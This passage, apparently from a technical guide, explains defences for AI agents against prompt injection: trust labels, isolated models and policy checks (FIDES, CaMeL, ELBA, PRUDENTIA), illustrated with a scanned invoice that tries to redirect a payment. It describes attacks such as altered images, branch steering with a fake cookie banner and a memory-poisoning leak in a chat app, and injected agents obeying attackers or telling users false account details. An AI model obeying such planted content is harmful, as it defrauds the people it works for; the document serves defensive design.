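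On the native route there is no extracted text to label. The picture or sound enters the context directly, and the label has to go on the context itself:

ℓ(context) = ℓ(item 1) ⊔ ℓ(item 2) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(item n)

A model's context consists of all the messages, images, recordings and tool results it receives. One untrusted invoice image makes the whole context untrusted. Everything the model then produces is also labelled untrusted, including tool calls and the account numbers in them, because an image can affect every token of the output.

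Software cannot tell which parts of an answer a picture influenced, because the model combines picture and prompt in its internal layers and returns a single stream of tokens. Marking only the sentences that describe the picture could therefore miss others it influenced. The pictures made by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues changed the tone of answers that were otherwise relevant, and nothing in those answers showed that the picture had affected them.

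The label also has to apply to images in which OCR finds no text, such as a supplier's photograph of a damaged pallet. If the application labels only what an extractor returns, the photograph enters the context unlabelled, even though it could contain pixel changes that steer the model. For the same reason, resized copies need the original's label, and recordings need a label even when the transcriber finds no speech.

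Extracted text lowers the context's trust label once the model reads it, just as a native image does. But software can hold the text back, pass on only specific details such as an amount or a date, or keep it away from the model that chooses the actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* notes that a context's label can otherwise soon become too restrictive for useful work. With a native image, the application can only decide whether a given model sees it.

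Deleting the picture afterwards doesn't return the conversation's label to trusted. In the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model's first reply already contained the attacker's instruction, so removing the picture after that reply would have left the instruction in the conversation. A new conversation can start with a trusted label if the application brings over only trusted items. If it also brings over the agent's summary of the old conversation, the new one is untrusted from its first message.

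## How can software enforce the label?

A trust label protects the accounts department only if a program reads it and can refuse the agent's requests. That program belongs in the application, which runs the agent's tool calls. It checks the labels on each call against a policy the company wrote in advance, so a criminal can't get around the check by rewording the invoice.

### The check before each tool call

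FIDES, a research system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works this way. Its planner is ordinary software that keeps the conversation history and picks the next step: query the language model, call a tool or answer the user. A surrounding program, the planning loop, carries out the step and returns the result to the planner. In the simplest version, labels move through the loop as follows:

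1. A tool returns structured data with a label on the whole result or on separate fields. An email can have a trusted time stamp and an untrusted body.
2. The planner adds the result to the conversation history. If the result is untrusted, the history becomes untrusted too.
3. The loop sends the history to the model and gives the model's output the history's label.
4. If the output is a tool call, the loop checks it against the policy and runs the tool only if the call passes.
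5. The tool's result takes the least trusted label among the call, its input values and any stored data the tool read. Whatever the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

Because of the last step, a line from an invoice stays untrusted after an agent copies it into a supplier's record.

The basic policy for a consequential call, such as a payment, is

ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Here ℓ_call is the label of the history from which the model chose the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the input values. A single untrusted item blocks the call. FIDES also has a policy for secrets, which lets information leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the information. This second policy limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection itself.

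On its own, this scheme would make the accounts assistant nearly useless, because once the agent has read one invoice, its history is untrusted and the loop blocks every later payment, even to suppliers the invoice didn't mention. FIDES is therefore designed to keep untrusted content out of the history.

### A second model without tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

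Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as a variable called VAR1. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user when the privileged model outputs an instruction to do so. The privileged model receives the names VAR1 and VAR2, but not the text of the email or the summary.

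Willison assumes that the quarantined model may follow an attacker's instructions at any time, and the design limits what the attacker gains from that. He allows one exception to the separation, when the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also fails if someone persuades the user to paste in a stranger's text, because the design treats everything the user enters as trusted.

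FIDES uses variables more sparingly. It hides a tool result only if the result would lower the history's label, so the planner's model can still read trusted results in full. FIDES also lets that model ask an isolated model a question and specify the type of answer, which it records in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among 500 registered suppliers carries about nine (log₂ 500), so neither has room for a written instruction. A company can therefore allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email to influence a consequential step without allowing free text from the same email to do so.

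The planner's model can open the variable if it needs the full text. Doing so makes the history untrusted, and the basic policy blocks consequential calls from then on.

Because untrusted values can stay in variables, the decision to make a call and the values inside it can have different labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* writes the more precise policy this allows as

ℓ_call ⊑ π_call and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every input i

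Each π is the least trusted label the company will accept in that position. T allows only trusted content, and U allows anything. For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted decision and a trusted recipient, but allowing the message text to come from a web search.

### CaMeL

Hiding a value from the privileged model doesn't make it correct. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The quarantined model would have to read the meeting notes to find which document Bob wanted and perhaps where to send it. If somebody had tampered with the notes, the quarantined model could return the wrong address, and the privileged model would use that address without seeing it.

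CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this flaw in the two-model design. It converts the user's request into a program in a Python-like language. As the program runs, CaMeL checks the data going into and out of each step to make sure it goes only where it should.

In CaMeL, the model writes the whole program before the agent reads any data, so a stranger's text cannot add a step to it. This also means CaMeL cannot do a task whose steps are written in the data, such as working through a to-do list that arrived by email. FIDES can read the list and plan from it, but its policy will then block any consequential step.

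### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office environments in which an agent handles email and files, books travel, does banking and uses Slack. AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. To test security, the researchers paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment and placed the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read.

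Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent built on GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded a few successes, which the researchers reviewed by hand and rejected. Some were calls that the policy had blocked, and others were actions that the policy permits, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.

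They also excluded cases in which the injection only changed the agent's words, for example by making it recommend a particular place to a traveller. The zero therefore refers only to forbidden tool calls and information leaks, and FIDES doesn't prevent misleading text from reaching the user.

The labels in this test were also better than most companies could produce. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, and FIDES would let through an attack in a field wrongly marked as trusted.

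The checks stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. OpenAI's o1, unlike GPT-4o, is a reasoning model.

| Environment | Plain agent without checks, GPT-4o | Plain agent with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
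| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

FIDES with GPT-4o completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the plain agent with checks and 84% for the plain agent without them. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made needless calls. Using o1 instead raised the average to 61%. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

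The most recent figures for CaMeL come from the developers of a competing system, ELBA. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes ELBA, in which the agent writes programs in Haskell and the language's own rules enforce the policy. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets a sub-agent keep using tools after it reads untrusted data, but reading the data lowers the sub-agent's privileges to those of the data's source. ELBA's developers ran both systems on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5.

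With policies on, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and ELBA completed 8 to 10. With policies off, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 and ELBA 14 to 18. ELBA's advantage is uncertain with so few tasks, although it was clearer in larger tests under attack. ELBA took about three times as long to run. CaMeL lost most of its tasks when the researchers turned on its policies, so the policies reduced task completion more than dividing the work between two models did.

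ELBA and CaMeL both resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack in every setting, even with policies off. This is weak evidence for the policies, because AgentDojo's fixed attacks no longer seem to work on these models. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case for ELBA by making its sub-agents carry out any injected instruction they received. Without policies, 16% to 42% of 735 injections then succeeded, depending on the model, while none succeeded with policies on. This is better evidence than a test with fixed attacks, because the policies stopped the injections even though the models had already obeyed the attacker. The researchers did not run this test on CaMeL.

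### Planning with fewer approvals

When a policy blocks a call, the application can ask a person to approve it. Willison expected people to tire of these requests and click "OK" as fast as possible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures how often an agent has to ask for approval, and introduces PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that plans its actions so that it asks less often.

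FIDES doesn't give the planning model the policies, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and have its later calls blocked. PRUDENTIA gives the model each tool's policy and the current label of the model's history. Before opening a variable, the model must give a reason for opening it and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted content, which means treating that content as trusted from then on. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs and each needs a consequential call. An agent that opened the email without endorsement would need ten approvals, but with endorsement it needs only one. The application's fixed rules determine when the agent must ask the user, so an injection cannot make the agent skip that step.

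The researchers ran four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The first asked for approval before every consequential call, and the other three asked only when a call failed the policy check.

| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Plain agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
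| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

The gain over FIDES depends on the model. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every call that failed the check. They did not test whether people can tell a good request from a bad one. They warn that an attacker could try to manipulate what the approval screen shows, and suggest that it display each item's label and origin.

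### Labels on scans and recordings

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES only on text, but its rules for moving labels don't depend on the type of data. A company could apply them to scans and recordings if it attaches the first label early enough.

Software should label a file at upload, while information about how it arrived is still available. Suppose an employee later tells the agent to read a scan in a certain folder. Because she typed the folder name, the input to the OCR tool is trusted, and a program that checked only the tool's inputs would mark the extracted text as trusted too. FIDES avoids this mistake by also taking into account the labels of stored data that a tool reads, but this works only if the stored scan has a label.

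OCR software returns the text, the position of each word and perhaps a confidence score. All of these depend on the scan, so the whole result should have the scan's label. FIDES attaches labels through small programs wrapped around its tools, and a company could wrap its OCR software and transcriber in the same way. Those programs also have to label details that look like part of the system but come from the sender, such as the file name, the document's title and the subject line of the email. To keep the planning model from reading the sender's file name as ordinary text, the application can substitute its own name, such as "scan 1".

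The planning model can then handle the scan without receiving its contents. It can send the variable "scan 1" to the OCR tool and get another variable back, or send a question about the picture to an isolated model that accepts images. The second option uses the native route, but the picture reaches only a model without tools. Pixel changes could still make that model return a false amount, but they cannot pass a written instruction to the planning model if the answer has to be a number.

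A voicemail works the same way, with one variable for the recording and another for the transcript. An employee's live spoken request is different, because the planning model has to read it to plan the task. FIDES trusts user messages by default. If someone nearby plays speech into her microphone, as in the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested, that speech enters the history with her label and passes the policy check. The application has to address this before it assigns the label, for example by giving speech too little authority to start a payment.

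### Agents that look at the screen

Some accounting programs offer no tools for an agent to call, so the agent has to use the mouse and keyboard. It takes a screenshot, decides where to click, and takes another screenshot to see the result. This causes two problems for label checks. First, the planning model needs the screenshot to choose its next step, and the screenshot may show untrusted content such as a supplier's invoice or an advertisement. Second, a request to click at a given point gives the policy very little information, since the same click might open a menu or approve a payment.

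The first problem is smaller if the agent receives the page as text divided into separate elements, rather than as a screenshot, which isn't divided into trusted and untrusted parts. PRUDENTIA's developers tested this with WASP, a benchmark that simulates Reddit and the programming site GitLab. They labelled posts and other user content as untrusted and hid this content in variables, but left the sites' own buttons and text boxes visible. Attackers diverted the plain agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. The tasks were easy for this design because the agent only had to upvote a post or write a comment, and never needed to read a stranger's text to decide what to do next.

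*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-model design to screenshots. The planning model never sees the screen. Before the first screenshot, it writes a complete program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie banner covering the page. When the program runs, an isolated vision model describes the screen, and another isolated query returns yes or no to a question from the program, such as whether a banner is visible. Ordinary software uses the answer to choose a branch. The vision model also supplies the position of anything the program needs to click.

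These programs are long because the planning model must account for many possibilities it cannot see. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallback steps that a given run never used.

The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop tasks, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure covers 109 tasks set aside for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The system solved 28% on the first attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to the accounts department because an agent that pays bills cannot usually try five times and keep the best result.

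The reported improvement of up to 19% for small open models also depends on repeated attempts. With the small model UI-TARS, the protected system solved 29.0% of all tasks within three attempts, compared with 24.4% for the unprotected model. Counted the same way, it solved 22.0% on the first attempt, slightly below the unprotected model.

The design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The researchers also built a version based on FIDES, which plans one step at a time. It solved a similar share of a smaller set of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

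An attacker cannot add a step to an existing program but can affect which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The vision model classified the advertisement as a cookie banner, so the program followed its normal branch for closing banners, and the click opened the attacker's website.

The researchers tried two extra checks. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, which stopped the attack for some types of advertisement but not others. The second asked another vision model to confirm the original model's answer, but it often couldn't tell false banners from real ones without also blocking legitimate actions. An advertisement with altered pixels got past this second check even when the researchers set it to favour security heavily.

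The researchers expect it to be harder to steer an agent into a fraudulent payment than to make it click on an advertisement. Closing a banner is a routine step in almost every plan, but to cause a payment, an attacker would have to predict a specific plan and mislead the vision model several times in a row. The researchers did not test this on payments.

They also left out the label policies of both CaMeL and FIDES, because a policy cannot be applied to a click without information about what is under the pointer. Their experiment therefore tests the separation of the two models, not the check before each call. They suggest translating clicks into meaningful actions as future work. Until such a translation exists, a company that wants label checks on payments should give its agent a payment tool with named inputs and block its access to the payment screen.

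### The blocked payment

With such a tool, the accounts assistant can process the scanned invoice without passing its contents to the planning model. The employee's request to process today's invoices is trusted. The mail tool returns the scan, which the application stores as an untrusted variable. OCR software extracts the text, which is also untrusted, and an isolated model takes the supplier's name, the amount and the new account number from it. Each of these goes into its own untrusted variable. The planning model then requests a payment using the variables for the account number and the amount.

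Whether the application blocks this call depends on the policy. The decision to pay is trusted because it is based on the employee's request and the names of some variables. In their AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues used a policy for sending money that checked only whether the decision was trusted, not the inputs. That policy would allow this payment to the criminal's account. The basic policy would block it, but would also block every payment whose amount comes from an invoice. A policy with a separate rule for each input can require a trusted account number and still accept an untrusted amount.

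| Source of the account number | Check the decision only | Require every input to be trusted | Require a trusted account, accept any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Company records, found with a supplier name the employee typed | Allows | Blocks, because the amount comes from the scan | Allows |
| Company records, found with the supplier name on the scan | Allows | Blocks | Blocks, unless the company accepts a choice from its list of suppliers |

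The last row matters because the employee didn't name a supplier. The company could write a policy that accepts a supplier the isolated model chooses from the company's list of registered suppliers. The invoice could still influence which one the model picks.

Software can also enforce such a rule by restricting where a tool's inputs come from. In one of the ELBA experiments, an agent compiled bibliographies with a tool that accepted only entries taken directly from a database of publications. The agent could not create such an entry itself. It produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002. A payment tool could similarly accept only account numbers taken directly from the company's records.

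The policy also has to cover the tool that changes supplier details. Otherwise the agent could copy the new account number into the company's records and then pay the account it finds there. FIDES adds a second safeguard because the copied number keeps its untrusted label in the records, so the payment still fails the check.

A false amount would get through. If a real invoice is for €4,800 and the altered scan shows €48,000, the agent would pay ten times the amount owed to the supplier's genuine account, even though every label was correct and the policy worked as written. The sender might be a dishonest supplier, or a criminal who plans to ask for a refund to a different account. An OCR error could have the same result. The company can limit the damage by having ordinary software compare the amount with the purchase order, which its own staff wrote.

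The invoice can still influence the employee. FIDES doesn't normally check answers to the user, so the agent could refuse the payment and then report that the supplier has moved to a new bank. Costa and colleagues point out that this statement keeps its untrusted label, so the application can display the label beside the statement or hide the statement. If the employee believes the statement and types the new account number herself, the number arrives in a trusted message and the payment passes the check.

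## What does the rule cost, and when may a label be raised?

The main objection to the labelling rule is that a single untrusted scan can stop an agent from doing useful work for the rest of its task. The scan makes the agent's output untrusted, and anything the agent computes from that output is untrusted too. When so much content is marked untrusted that the system can no longer do its job, researchers call it over-labelling or label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it "label explosion".

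### One scan among ten documents

Suppose the accounts assistant summarises ten documents about a supplier. The company's staff wrote nine of them, and the tenth is a scan from the supplier. The assistant saves one sentence of the summary in its memory, which already holds 29 trusted notes. A week later, the employee asks for ten payments to other suppliers, and the application loads the whole memory into the context.

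| Step | What goes in | Untrusted inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 10 documents | 1 | Untrusted |
| Memory note | 1 summary | 1 | Untrusted |
| Context of the later task | 1 typed request and 30 notes | 1 | Untrusted |
| Payments in the later task | 10 calls requested from that context | 10 | Ten blocked calls or ten requests for approval |

None of the ten payments is related to the scan. The problem also gets worse as the agent reads more documents. If each document has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted, the probability that all n documents are trusted is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% for ten documents and 12% for twenty.

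The labels in the table are still justified, because a hidden instruction in the scan could have affected any sentence of the summary. Most scans contain no such instruction, but the precaution burdens the company anyway. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule, which gives a model's response the labels of everything the model received, "may be overly conservative". Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the rule.

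### Labels on separate fields

An application can label parts of a document separately if the source of each part is known. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages, or labelling web text by the site it came from. Once a model has received the text as one stream of tokens, the tokens themselves don't show where these boundaries are.

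Labelling each field of the scan separately does little, because every word on it has the same source, so the name, amount and account number are all untrusted.

Labels on values are also insufficient when untrusted content decides whether a step runs at all. Suppose the agent's plan is to pay today if the scan is marked urgent. The account number and the amount may both come from company records, but the sender controls the timing. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one request to the next, covers this case by giving each step s the label

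λ_eff(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here λ(x₁) to λ(xₙ) are the labels of the values the step uses, and pc is the label of the conditions under which it runs. The payment inside the "urgent" branch is therefore untrusted even though its inputs are trusted. This approach doesn't require measuring influence inside a model, but it does require a plan that software can read.

### Labels only from inputs that mattered

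Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed dropping the labels of documents that an answer did not need. Their system, developed largely at Microsoft, first answers from all the documents. It then computes how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from the trusted documents alone, and accepts the trusted label if

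U(all documents) − U(trusted documents) ≤ λ

U is minus the perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. The developer will tolerate a loss in U of up to λ, which the researchers set to 0.2 in their agent experiment. If the mean probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 without the untrusted documents, perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.25, which is less than 0.2, so the answer passes. If it falls to 0.7, perplexity rises to 1.43, which is more than 0.2, and the answer stays untrusted.

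When an answer passes, the system discards it, runs the model again on only the trusted documents, and returns the new answer. The second run provides the security because its context contains no untrusted documents, even when the estimate of influence is wrong. A wrong estimate may still make the answer worse.

For the agent experiment, the researchers wrote 40 chats by hand in which an assistant could search the web, email or a calendar. The untrusted material was unnecessary in 20 of them. The system raised the label in 17 of these 20 with the smaller of two Llama-2 models and in 19 with the larger.

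Results were weaker on questions about news articles, where a better label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The smaller model found it in 57% of these cases and the larger in 39%, which is below the 50% minimum claimed for every dataset in the paper's introduction. When the system chose the trusted label, the answer had needed the untrusted article in 23% of cases with the smaller model and 19% with the larger.

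Llama-2 is an old model and the agent experiment was tiny, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The security argument does not depend on the rates. However, an attacker can keep the label low by adding distracting material, which would leave the company with the original over-labelling.

The method would not help with the supplier summary if the employee wanted to know what the scan said, because the answer depends on the scan. For other questions, such as which account to pay, the developer may know in advance that the answer has to be trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the application can then skip the search and retrieve only trusted documents.

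### Measuring influence inside a model

Other methods keep the original answer and estimate which inputs influenced it, so their security depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious tests can miss an influence. One test removes an input and checks whether the output changes. If an account number appears both on a scan and in an email, removing only one of them may not change the output, so the test would count neither as an influence.

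Another test measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. This sensitivity contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token the model produced. If the model answers "yes" with 99% probability, the factor is 0.01, even if the scan alone determined the answer. In one fifth of the outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, the produced token had a probability above 99%.

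Xu and colleagues use attention, the mechanism through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. A model can attend to an input without using it, so their tool, Sightline, learns from annotated examples which patterns of attention indicate use. They tested it on 19,672 pairs of inputs and outputs from open-source programs. With a threshold set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and the policy still blocked the tool call in every attack.

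The 1% figure is an average for new cases that resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker can look for unusual cases, so the figure is not a limit on successful attacks. Xu and colleagues also found that only 12% to 14% of inputs had no influence on the output, so even a perfect measure of influence would leave the labels from the rest in place. Much over-labelling probably comes from documents that influenced the answer exactly as the user wanted, and no measure of influence can safely remove those labels.

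Both teams developed their methods for text. A company would need to test them separately before relying on them for a scan that reaches the model by the native route.

### Graded labels

A label can have more than two values. *GIF* (2026) grades influence by measuring how strongly small changes to part of the input would shift the model's output, so a policy could ignore influences below a threshold. This approach builds on research into leaks of secrets, where the amount of information that escapes is often a reasonable guide to the harm. It is a poor guide for prompt injection, because an attacker needs only one bit to change a yes-or-no decision about a payment. The measure also relies on the kind of sensitivity that, according to Xu and colleagues, almost disappears when the model is confident.

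GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* grades sources instead. Merged code changes rank highest, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. Content from other contributors comes next, then content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history, and finally content from blocked users. The developer sets a minimum level, and the filter keeps anything below it from the agent.

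The scheme also gives everything in a private project the second-highest level, so a supplier's letter would gain that level if an employee pasted it into the project, even though an outsider wrote it.

Grades let a company set different requirements for different actions. An agent might be allowed to use a long-standing supplier's scan to draft a reply that an employee will read, while a payment would require a higher grade. Labels still spread, because a mixture takes the lowest grade of anything in it.

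Few products have adopted trust labels of any kind. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found none that offered them to users as of April 2026. They blame a mismatch between such labels and the way users think about data, and argue that effort alone does not explain the absence because less demanding versions exist. GitHub's scheme may avoid much of that mismatch, because its levels follow roles that a project's members already know, such as owner and contributor.

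### Fresh contexts

The application can also start a new context for each document. If the accounts assistant summarises the ten documents separately, nine summaries are trusted and one is not. The application does not need to estimate how much the untrusted document influenced the other nine summaries, because the model did not receive that document when it wrote them. If a model then combines all ten summaries into one, the combined summary is untrusted.

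The order of work also matters. An agent can make the payments that depend only on company records before it opens the scan. Little protection remains after that, as PRUDENTIA, the version of FIDES that needs fewer approvals, shows. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, once PRUDENTIA opens one untrusted variable without endorsement, it opens all the others too, because its context is already untrusted.

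Separate contexts make documents harder to compare. Ordinary software can compare two amounts, but checking whether a supplier's letter contradicts its contract requires a model to read both. The application can run that check in an untrusted context with no payment tool and show the answer to the employee.

### Labels lost in summaries and memory

A paraphrase loses the original's label unless the application copies the label to it. Searching for matching words later may not link the two texts. If an agent translates into English a German request to use a new account, the request is the same, but the two versions may share hardly any words.

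Xu and colleagues count an input as reaching the output if it is rewritten, translated or summarised there, or if it determines a decision, a calculated value or the output's format. The scan can therefore influence a summary that reads only "pay this supplier first", even if the summary repeats none of the scan's text.

Memory can prolong an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a vulnerability in ChatGPT's Mac app that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in 2024. Instructions in an untrusted document or website could be stored in the app's memory, which was supposed to hold the user's preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by placing them in the address of an invisible image. Starting a new conversation did not stop the leak, because the app carried the instructions over.

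To prevent this, an application can check the label on each memory note and load only trusted notes into a context that plans actions. In the example with ten documents, the ten later payments would pass the check. An isolated model could still read the untrusted note when somebody needed it. If the agent condenses its memory, it should condense trusted and untrusted notes separately, or a single untrusted note will make the whole memory untrusted.

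### When may somebody endorse content?

Suppliers change banks, so the company sometimes needs to act on untrusted content. Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision to treat particular untrusted content as trusted for a stated purpose. The decision must come from an authorised person or a rule the company wrote in advance, and it needs a narrow purpose, an end date and some evidence.

Whoever endorses content should have authority over the action it would cause. An employee who is not allowed to change bank details should not be able to endorse a scan that would change them. The agent should not endorse anything, because the content may already have influenced it.

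GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance lets a project's maintainers endorse a contribution with a thumbs-up or a heart, if the developer has turned this feature on. By default, GitHub counts reactions only from people at the "approved" level or above, and lets the same people demote content with a thumbs-down. Endorsing this way takes little effort, but people also use a thumbs-up to be friendly, so a maintainer could endorse text she has only skimmed.

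The purpose should be as narrow as the task allows. PRUDENTIA can relabel a whole email as trusted, which is reasonable if the user has read all of it. A picture is more dangerous to endorse because the employee's endorsement would also cover things the model may see and she may not, such as faint text, pixel changes and words that appear only after resizing. She can instead endorse an account number that the application has extracted and displayed, and the application can pass on that number without the picture.

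An endorsement should apply only to the exact version the employee saw and should normally end with the task. Otherwise the sender could replace a linked file after she endorsed it, or the agent could reuse the content for a purpose she never considered. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" buttons keep expanding an agent's permissions, with no systematic way to reduce them.

Siddiqui and colleagues describe a less formal kind of endorsement. In their example, an IT administrator confirms a command that first came from an untrusted website. Their system then raises the answer's label because the answer no longer depends on the website. However, a trusted source can repeat a claim without confirming it. An employee might copy a new account number into an internal note to warn colleagues about it, and a system that checked only whether a trusted source contained the number could mistake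 the warning for an endorsement.

### What counts as evidence?

A request to pay into a new account could draw on several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The account matches the company's own record | The company already had this account on file | The record may be out of date or wrong |
| The value has a fixed format | It has no room for a written instruction | The value may be false |
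| The supplier signed the file | The holder of the supplier's key signed it, and nobody has changed it since | The supplier may be dishonest, or a criminal may have the key |
| An employee approved the request | Somebody with authority had a chance to check it | She may have approved it without checking |

A match with an independent record is the most useful check for routine payments. The application can pay the account number in the record and ignore the one on the scan, so nobody has to raise the scan's label. If the account numbers differ, an employee can call the supplier on a phone number from the company's records. The phone number on the invoice is not independent, because a forger could have chosen it.

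A fixed format is enough to let the planning model receive a value such as an account number, but not enough to justify a payment to that account, because a criminal's account number can have a valid format too.

A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since signing. For the labelling rule, a valid signature narrows the set of possible authors by ruling out people who might have altered the file in transit. The supplier remains in the set and still has no right to instruct the company's agent.

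A signature also covers everything in the file, including a hidden text layer or a paragraph the supplier copied from somebody else, but not the text the company's OCR software later extracts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows that authenticated origin might justify a more permissive policy, but warns that authentication does not show that content is safe or correct and should not automatically confer trust.

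Human approval is the most familiar of these checks. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 production systems. They consider people indispensable because only the user knows what she intended, but they also say that current systems use her attention badly. One request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and users end up clicking OK automatically.

The accounts department would have the same problem. If it processes 10,000 invoices a year and two are fraudulent, an agent that asks for approval of every payment makes 5,000 requests for each fraud. An employee who approves them all without looking will be right 99.98% of the time, so she will see little reason to check. If the agent asks only when the account number differs from the company's records, and this happens 50 times a year including both frauds, one request in 25 involves a fraud. She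 would then have time to call the supplier about each one.

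## What should be logged when text is extracted?

A provenance record is a log entry that identifies the source of a piece of content, the process that produced it and the trust label it received. An employee who phones a supplier about a changed account number needs to know which document the number came from, as does anyone who later investigates why the agent paid that account. The application should write the record, because an agent's own report of its work is model output, which an injection can change.

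The company needs to store both the scan and the extracted text, along with the details that connect them, because the text doesn't preserve how the page looked and the scan alone doesn't show how the OCR software read it.

### The record for the scanned invoice

Suppose the invoice arrived by email as a one-page PDF, and the company's OCR software extracted its text. The table shows the record for that text, with invented values.

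| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Which event is this, and when did it happen? | 50117; 6 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Original | Which file did the text come from, and where is it now? | "Scan 1"; hash beginning 7c1e09ab; evidence store, item 8812 |
| Origin | Who supplied the file, and by what path? | Email attachment from an outside address; sender's identity unconfirmed |
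| Version read | What did the extractor or model receive? | Page 1 as a picture of 2,480 × 3,508 pixels; hash beginning 41d0f6c2; item 8813; no model received the picture |
| Extractor | Which software produced the text, and with what settings? | Company's OCR program, version 5.2; German and English; no prompt |
| Extracted text | What did the next program receive? | 1,204 characters; hash beginning e95b3370; item 8814 |
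| Region or time span | Where does a passage appear in the original? | New account number: 210 to 720 pixels from the left, 3,310 to 3,352 from the top |
| Speaker | Who spoke, and how does the system know? | Not applicable |
| Confidence | How certain was the extractor of its reading? | 0.98 for the account number |
| Trust label | May the agent follow instructions in this text? | Untrusted |
| Rule | Why does the text have this label? | Labelling rules, version 12: the scan is untrusted, so its text is too |
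| Endorsement | Has anybody decided to trust part of it, for what purpose and until when? | None at this time |
| Later use | Which contexts received it, and which tool calls followed? | Entered separately, with a reference to 50117 |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that the file in the evidence store is the one the OCR software read. The record also needs the location of a stored copy, because the file's contents can't be recovered from the hash.

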